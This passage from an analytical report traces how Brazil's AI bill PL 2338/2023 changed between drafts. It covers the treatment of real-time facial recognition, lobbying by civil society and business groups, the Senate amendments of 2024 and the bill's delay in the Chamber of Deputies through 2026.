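| Offenders caught in the act | Any crime | Crimes with a maximum sentence above two years | Crimes punishable by more than two years in prison, if police inform a judge at once |
| Wanted people | No such case | Recapture of escaped defendants, arrest warrants, and restrictions ordered by a court | As in April 2024 |

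The 2023 version was stricter in practice than the later ones, although it looks like a permission and they look like bans. It required a specific federal law, which Brazil did not have, so police would have had to wait until Congress passed one. That amounts to a moratorium, which Silva had asked for in 2022. The April 2024 text removed this requirement, and only the first of its four exceptions needed a judge's approval in advance. All four still had to be proportionate, strictly necessary and subject to judicial control, and a public official had to review the software's result.

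The 2023 text let the police use facial recognition for any crime in progress, and later versions narrowed this to more serious crimes. But the exception for arrest warrants matters far more. A large city always has people wanted on a warrant, so the police always have a reason to keep the cameras running. The judge who signed the warrant approved an arrest and may never have considered whether the police should scan a city's commuters to make it.

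The rule the Senate approved is also looser than the one in the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, although Silva had asked for a rule stricter than Europe's. Both ban real-time identification for policing, with exceptions, but the EU limits the search for suspects to a list of serious crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years. It also requires a national law and approval from a judge or an independent authority, with a short delay allowed in emergencies.

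Silva's coalition, the Coalizão Direitos na Rede (2024), objected to the preliminary text on 9 May 2024 in a joint submission with five other groups. One was Tire Meu Rosto da Sua Mira ("get my face out of your sights"), a campaign to ban facial recognition in public security. Silva's name is not on the document. The groups asked the rapporteur to delete all four exceptions and complained that he had removed the requirement for a federal law, a requirement they called one of the bill's minimum guarantees.

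The groups gave both of Silva's reasons. First, they wrote that studies find more errors for Black people, especially Black women, and they described wrongful stops in which police in Bahia violently confronted a mother and her son, and officers in Sergipe escorted a football fan through a packed stadium. Sergipe gave up its system after the mistake. Second, they argued that the cameras scan everyone who passes, whether or not they are in the database, and so discourage people from exercising their rights. They added that the exception for crimes in progress could greatly enlarge the databases.

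The groups objected to biometric identification "in real time or not", but their proposed amendment kept the words "in real time". So police could still have recorded a demonstration and identified the participants the next day, which would discourage protest just as much.

The submission also addressed autonomous weapons, which the preliminary text allowed if humans kept meaningful control over them. The groups wanted this bill to ban such weapons and a separate law to deal with them in detail. The rapporteur had replaced the list of high-risk uses with criteria for regulators to apply later. The groups asked him to restore ten of the original uses, including health, education and hiring. They left biometrics and predictive policing out of this request because they wanted both prohibited.

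### The dispute in the Chamber of Deputies

On 26 November 2025 Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the bill's rapporteur in the Chamber of Deputies, made the opposite criticism, calling the rule approved by the Senate "too restrictive". He said Congress could not restrict facial recognition in this way because doing so would affect essential sectors such as public security.

The coalition and the campaign replied on 18 December in the statement that Transparência Brasil published. They argued that the exceptions already cover every current use of the technology in Brazilian policing and prosecution. If so, the police would lose very little, and Ribeiro's complaint is hard to understand. They also argued that the exceptions fall outside the bill's oversight system. The 2023 text applied the duties for high-risk uses to biometric identification, but those duties may not apply to a use that the law first prohibits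 and then exempts.

Their evidence was partly about money. Smart Sampa, São Paulo's camera programme, costs about 10 million reais a month, and Bahia has spent 600 million reais on facial recognition since 2019. O Panóptico estimated that Bahia's money could have paid for 1,500 ambulances, 300 emergency care units, or 32 years of funding for a major hospital. A supporter of the technology can fairly ask how many dangerous people the cameras found, and the statement says only that Bahia's system had a low hit rate.

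The coalition also cited individual cases. In April 2025, a Smart Sampa camera in a health clinic wrongly matched an 80-year-old man to a wanted rapist, and police held him for ten hours. In Sergipe, the software misidentified the same woman twice at one event in 2024, and the second mistake might have been avoided if someone had recorded the first. In Rio de Janeiro, police took a public servant from a conference on racial equality to the station. The coalition concluded that the errors are systematic and mainly affect Black people. Individual cases alone cannot establish this, but the studies of error rates also suggest it.

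The groups also made a constitutional argument that applies even if the technology makes no errors. They wrote that comparing a whole population with criminal databases treats every citizen as a potential offender and so violates the presumption of innocence. This is a legal version of Silva's second reason. But they closed by asking for control mechanisms and limits on biometric technologies, rather than the ban without exceptions requested in May 2024.

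Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, was considering its own rules on biometric data and held a public consultation from 2 June to 1 August 2025. It asked 18 questions in five groups, one of them on facial recognition (ANPD, 2025). Such rules may not apply to much of policing, because the data protection law largely exempts public security. The coalition maintains that the law's principles still apply to public security, and says the ANPD has taken the same view.

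Ribeiro was still rapporteur in late August 2026, according to PB Agora's *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital* (2026). By then a second bill had moved ahead of his in the Chamber. PL 1828/2023, by the deputy Rodrigo Gambale, covers only facial recognition and other automated biometric identification by public bodies and operators of essential public services. The Chamber passed it and sent it to the Senate, which registered it on 1 September 2026. Senado Federal's *Projeto de Lei n° 1828, de 2023* (2026) lists it as awaiting referral.

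Câmara dos Deputados' *Câmara pode votar projeto que regulamenta uso de câmeras de reconhecimento facial* (2026) describes rapporteur Isnaldo Bulhões Jr.'s substitute text, which was before deputies in July. The text would allow facial recognition cameras in bus, train and metro stations, inside carriages, on public streets and in public buildings. Operators would have to be transparent, keep the data secure and respect fundamental rights. A search for a missing person would need a formal request from a relative or a competent authority, a time limit and an auditable record.

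That text also bans "mass surveillance", which is hard to reconcile with the rest of it. By Silva's reasoning, a camera that checks every passenger on a metro platform is mass surveillance, whatever the operator does with the results. The ban could still stop a city from storing everyone's movements, if the law defined mass surveillance that way.

PL 2338/2023, as the Senate approved it, prohibits real-time identification in public with listed exceptions, while the July text of PL 1828/2023 permits the cameras under listed conditions. Under Pacheco's original article, PL 1828/2023 could have served as the specific federal law that police needed, but a judge would still have had to approve each use. If Congress now passes both bills without settling which one prevails, police forces will have good reason to rely on the more permissive one.

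## What did he say about industry lobbying, and how did the text change?

In an interview in April 2023, a month before Pacheco filed the bill, Silva said the loudest part of the private sector was lobbying against social control of technology. In Brazilian politics, "social control" usually means that citizens help shape public policy and monitor those who carry it out. His criticism was therefore mainly about who supervises AI, and he directed it at only some companies. He said little about the bill itself in 2024 and doesn't seem to have commented publicly on each new draft. The Coalizão Direitos na Rede and its member organisations did, but their views are not necessarily his.

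### What business groups asked for

A week after Silva testified in October 2023, the software association ABES and other business groups argued for delay in *A regulação da inteligência artificial no Brasil deve levar em conta*, an open letter from the Coalizão pela Inovação e Responsabilidade em Inteligência Artificial. They pointed out that the Commission of Jurists had delivered its draft only a month after Brazilians first got access to a generative AI platform. The European rules that inspired the bill were still being negotiated, and the G7 countries were drafting their own principles. Britain, Japan, Singapore and Australia had settled on principles and voluntary agreements for the time being. The signatories asked the CTIA to extend its work, wait for the G7, and presume that companies following international technical standards also comply with the law.

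They also wanted sector regulators to write the detailed rules, without the bill's general risk categories. Their example was the civil aviation agency, ANAC, which had issued 4,098 resolutions and ordinances since 2006. ANAC presumably has more expertise in aviation than a new AI authority would. They cited an estimate that generative AI could raise Brazil's productivity by about 1.5 percentage points over ten years, and warned that the bill's liability rules and penalties would be among the strictest in the world and would drive research away.

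The argument for sector regulators is strong where a competent one exists, but no equivalent of ANAC supervises the software that police forces use, which was one of Silva's main concerns. The argument for waiting became much weaker when the European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024. The productivity estimate describes gains the technology might bring, but the signatories did not estimate how much the bill would reduce them.

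On 3 May 2024, Rony Vainzof, who had spoken for Fiesp at the October hearing, signed a more detailed submission, Fórum Empresarial's *Marco Regulatório da IA* (2024). He signed for 24 business entities from more than ten sectors, including payments, shopping centres and private universities. The entities accepted that AI can concentrate power and amplify unlawful discrimination. But they argued that consumer law, data protection law and existing regulators' rules already dealt with many of these risks, and that a second layer of rules would be costly and create conflicts over who was in charge. They said almost every organisation would soon have AI somewhere in its systems, so new rights for everyone affected could lead to lawsuits on an unprecedented scale. They also noted that Brazil, the world's ninth-largest economy, ranked only 35th in one global comparison of AI and 16th in another.

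Their faith in existing law is least convincing on policing, because the data protection law largely exempts public security. Their objection that the bill was being rushed was stronger. The preliminary text of April 2024 had grown from about 40 articles to 70, and the committee hoped to vote in May so that the president could sign the law during the G20 summit in November. ITS, a technology policy institute, also thought two weeks was too short for comments, and on 17 May it complained that the Senate had not yet published any of the comments.

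Silva's charge fits one of the entities' requests especially well. They asked the Senate to delete the articles on the central authority's powers and leave coordination to a panel of regulators of equal rank. They wanted a larger role for industry self-regulation, within legal limits. But they also asked for a longer consultation that would include civil society, so they did not oppose public participation in writing the law.

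### Pontes's substitute and the April draft

In late 2023, Senator Marcos Pontes, the committee's vice-chair, proposed a substitute text with 22 articles, compared with 45 in Pacheco's. The rapporteur, Gomes (2024), summarised it in his June report. Pontes would have measured risk by the probability and impact of harm, and matched developers' and operators' duties to the level of risk. The federal government would have named a supervisor and created a National Council on AI to guide and oversee the field. One of the text's nine chapters dealt with public funding, training and cybersecurity, but none dealt mainly with the rights of affected people or with workers.

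This was close to what the business groups had asked for in November, though Pontes had given his own reasons at the October hearing for disliking the bill's categories. The resemblance doesn't show that anyone in industry wrote his text. Gomes adopted only the statements of principle from Pontes's text.

Gomes's preliminary text of April 2024 replaced the high-risk list with criteria and created the SIA, a national system in which a central authority would coordinate the sector regulators. It also provided for certification, self-regulation and supervised trials of new products. The Fórum Empresarial entities welcomed these provisions, the more flexible criteria and the recognition of sector regulators. They objected to the central authority's position above the other regulators, the preliminary risk assessment, the algorithmic impact assessment for high-risk systems and the rights that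 applied to every system. The text would also have made developers and operators of high-risk systems liable without proof of fault, and in other cases they would have been presumed at fault.

### What Gomes changed in June

Gomes presented his full substitute text in June. The table compares it with the five main requests the business entities made in May.

| Business request | June 2024 text |
|---|---|
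| Leave liability to existing law | Mostly granted. The Civil Code and the Consumer Code apply, but judges may shift the burden of proof to the defendant |
| Delete the central authority's powers | Mostly refused. The authority can issue binding general rules, order audits and impose penalties, but sector regulators prevail on technical questions in their own markets |
| No new rights covering every system | Partly granted. The rights to an explanation, a challenge and human review apply only to systems that are high-risk or have relevant legal effects |
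| No new penalties | Refused. Fines can still reach 50 million reais per infraction, and anyone who supplies or uses a prohibited system must receive at least a fine |
| Lighter internal duties | Partly granted. Both kinds of assessment remain, but sector regulators can relax some duties, small firms get separate criteria, and most rules start after two years instead of one |

The concession on liability is only partial. The Civil Code already makes people liable without proof of fault when their activity is inherently risky, and under the June text, judges must consider the bill's definition of high risk when they apply that rule. A victim of a high-risk system might still win without proving fault, but only if a judge agreed that the rule applied.

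Several other changes went against business interests or had nothing to do with them. The list of prohibited uses grew from three to seven. The additions include autonomous weapons, which the coalition had asked Gomes to ban, although the text exempts systems used only for national defence. The text also bans systems that use the traits or past behaviour of people or groups to estimate their risk of offending. Azevedo, Buarque and Pereira had proposed a similar ban for individuals in 2023. But the text also allows administrative authorities to profile individuals to predict offences, which it classes as a high-risk use. A court would have to decide how both rules can apply.

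Gomes also brought back a list of high-risk uses, as the coalition and its allies had requested in May. Its thirteen entries now included emotion recognition and the large-scale recommendation of content to keep people engaged for longer. Medical uses counted as high-risk only if they posed a relevant risk to someone's physical or mental integrity, which partly answered Pontes's objection about breast cancer diagnosis. Gomes wrote in his report that credit scoring should remain high-risk, but his list doesn't name it, so its status would depend on whether credit counts as an essential private service.

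Senator Carlos Viana, who chaired the committee, had proposed taking credit scoring and most biometric systems off the list. Gomes largely agreed about biometrics, arguing that widespread use had shown that such systems generally could not cause significant harm. That claim is hard to reconcile with the evidence Silva had presented to the same committee, though it is plausible for unlocking a phone.

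Viana also wanted to stop the authority from updating the lists. Gomes refused, arguing that Congress legislates too slowly to keep up with the technology. But his new article lets regulators add only to the high-risk list, while Pacheco's bill let the authority add to the prohibited list too. This matters for Silva's method because it starts from recorded harms. If a harm came to light after the law passed, regulators could impose extra duties on the use that caused it, but only Congress could ban that use.

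The rights of affected people also became weaker in less visible ways. Pacheco had given organisations fifteen days to explain a decision, while Gomes required an explanation only within a "reasonable" time. Operators could now avoid human review if it would take disproportionate effort, not only if it was impossible, though they would still have to offer an effective alternative. Pacheco's definition of indirect discrimination had required a reasonable and legitimate justification for a criterion, while Gomes's exempted any criterion that was not "abusive and unlawful". This is circular, because a court would use the definition to decide whether the criterion was unlawful.

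Impact assessments became more open in some respects. Affected groups were to take part whenever possible, depending on the risk and the organisation's size, though regulators could waive this. Developers would have to share their assessments with the authority, and public bodies would have to publish their preliminary assessments of every system, whatever its risk. But Gomes dropped the requirement that assessors be functionally independent.

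He added a section on workers, but it gave employers no new duties. A council of regulators would work with the Ministry of Labour on guidelines to limit job losses, make workplaces safer and encourage collective bargaining.

### The postponed votes and the last changes

The CTIA took almost six more months to approve a text. Senado Federal's *Pauta da 16ª Reunião* (2024), the agenda for 18 June, lists 49 new amendments awaiting Gomes's opinion. Viana then postponed the vote planned for July. Congresso em Foco attributes the delays to disagreements involving industry and the big technology companies over the report.

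Gomes read out a new version on 28 November. In an opinion article for Brasil de Fato, the researchers Jonas Valente and Helena Martins criticised it for letting many more projects qualify for simplified duties, including those "of public interest" and those that serve the government's industrial policy. They feared that the law's main safeguards would apply to very little with such broad exceptions. But regulators kept the power to add high-risk uses, even though opponents had pushed for a closed list.

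Workers lost the most in this version. According to Valente and Martins, it removed measures against mass dismissals, along with a guarantee of human review for automated decisions about workers. Neither was in the June text, so both must have been added during the months of negotiation. The National Confederation of Industry (CNI) had wanted the worker protections removed, and Valente and Martins say that the federal government also began pressing for a weaker law once its economic ministries joined the talks. Their article is good evidence of what the text lost, but they oppose the CNI, so they are less reliable on who was responsible.

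The São Paulo engineers' union, SEESP, took a more favourable view, crediting the November version with improving the protection of labour rights in its *Nota Legislativa PL 2338 2023*. The critics' account is more convincing because they name the rules that disappeared, and because one organisation that supported the text agreed with them. Data Privacy Brasil, a member of Silva's coalition, backed Gomes's text in its *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (3 December 2024), despite what it called setbacks for workers' fundamental rights.

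Data Privacy Brasil also said that powerful parts of industry were still trying to remove the copyright chapter, exempt more stages of development and prototyping from impact assessment, and delete the rule on systems that recommend content to hold people's attention.

The committee was due to vote that day, but senators from both the government and the opposition objected to parts of the wording. Gomes gave them 48 hours to respond, and Viana announced that the vote would then go ahead with or without a consensus. The CTIA approved the text on 5 December.

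Gomes accepted an amendment from Senator Marcos Rogério that took recommendation systems off the high-risk list, according to Pulitzer Center's *How Conflicts Between the Executive and Big Techs Shaped Brazil’s AI Regulation* (2024), a report by the news outlet Núcleo. The platforms wanted this change, and so did opposition senators, who feared that the law would lead to censorship. Reporters Without Borders blamed both technology companies and far-right parties for the removal. Gomes rejected other proposals from the CNI and the ministry responsible for industry. The copyright chapter stayed in the bill, although technology associations had warned that it could make AI development in Brazil unworkable.

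Núcleo's sources in the Senate called it "common knowledge" that technology companies were drafting amendments for senators. This supports Silva's general charge, but the sources were unnamed and did not link any company to a particular clause. Núcleo asked for the names of visitors to the Senate from 3 to 5 December, and the Senate refused, citing the data protection law.

The full Senate approved the bill on 10 December. Paula Guedes, of the coalition's working group on AI, told Brasil de Fato that the text guaranteed the minimum needed for safe use of AI and that the Chamber should take up further changes. André Fernandes, another coalition member, had been less satisfied with the November version, telling the outlet that much had left the high-risk category and that some binding rules had become mere good practice.

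### Silva's demands and the approved text

The table compares the approved text with Silva's requests from 2022 and 2023. It relies on Brasil de Fato's summary of the approved bill and, in the rows marked "June", on the detailed wording of Gomes's substitute text. Senators may have changed some of that wording in the autumn. "Partly met" means the text covers part of a request or treats the AI use in question more strictly than Pacheco's bill did.

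| Demand | Result | What the text provides |
|---|---|---|
| Ban facial recognition in public space | Partly met | A ban on real-time identification, with four exceptions |
| Ban emotion recognition | Partly met | High risk; Pacheco's bill required only that people be told (June) |
| Ban predictive policing and hot spotting | Partly met | A ban on estimating the risk that people or groups will offend, with no mention of places (June) |
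| Ban psychometric manipulation and behavioural models for marketing | Partly met | A ban on subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities where they lead to harm; ordinary targeted advertising remains lawful |
| Ban pricing by emotional state | Not met | On neither list (June) |
| Ban the tracking of workers | Not met | High risk, as in Pacheco's bill (June) |
| Better information for affected people | Partly met | Prior notice for everyone, but explanations only for high-risk systems and those with relevant legal effects (June) |
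| Proof before release that a system respects rights | Partly met | Developers share their assessments with the authority, but don't need its approval (June) |
| A say for affected groups in impact assessments | Partly met | Participation "whenever possible", which regulators can waive (June) |
| An autonomous supervisor that includes vulnerable groups, academics and unions | Partly met | The data protection authority, ANPD, oversees a system of state bodies, self-regulation bodies and specialists |
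| Measurement of environmental effects | Partly met | Developers of general-purpose models document the impacts they can't avoid (June) |
| Transparency about the workers who train AI | Not met | No such duty (June) |
| An explicit commitment against racism | Not met | Race is a protected characteristic, but the text does not mention racism (June) |
| Schools that teach pupils to question AI | Met | "Critical algorithmic literacy" joins the national policy on digital education (June) |

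### The bill in the Chamber of Deputies

The Chamber's AI committee held hearings in 2025, including the September hearing where Pablo Nunes presented his figures on facial recognition. The bill then stalled. In *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*, Lins (2026) reports that on 9 June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week. Motta said that Aguinaldo Ribeiro had not finished his report and that other business was blocking the agenda. He also wanted to talk to the Senate first, since it would have to consider any changes the deputies made.

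By mid-July, Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections, as Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported. Whether or not business groups caused the delay, it has given them far more time than they asked for in 2023. It also means none of the bill's bans or rights is in force, although companies already had to meet the Superior Electoral Court's strict requirements for the 2026 campaign.

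Congress has meanwhile received narrower proposals, such as PL 846/2026 on AI governance in the public sector. PL 2338/2023 was still under discussion in the Chamber on 1 October 2026, with 37 other proposals attached to it, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026).
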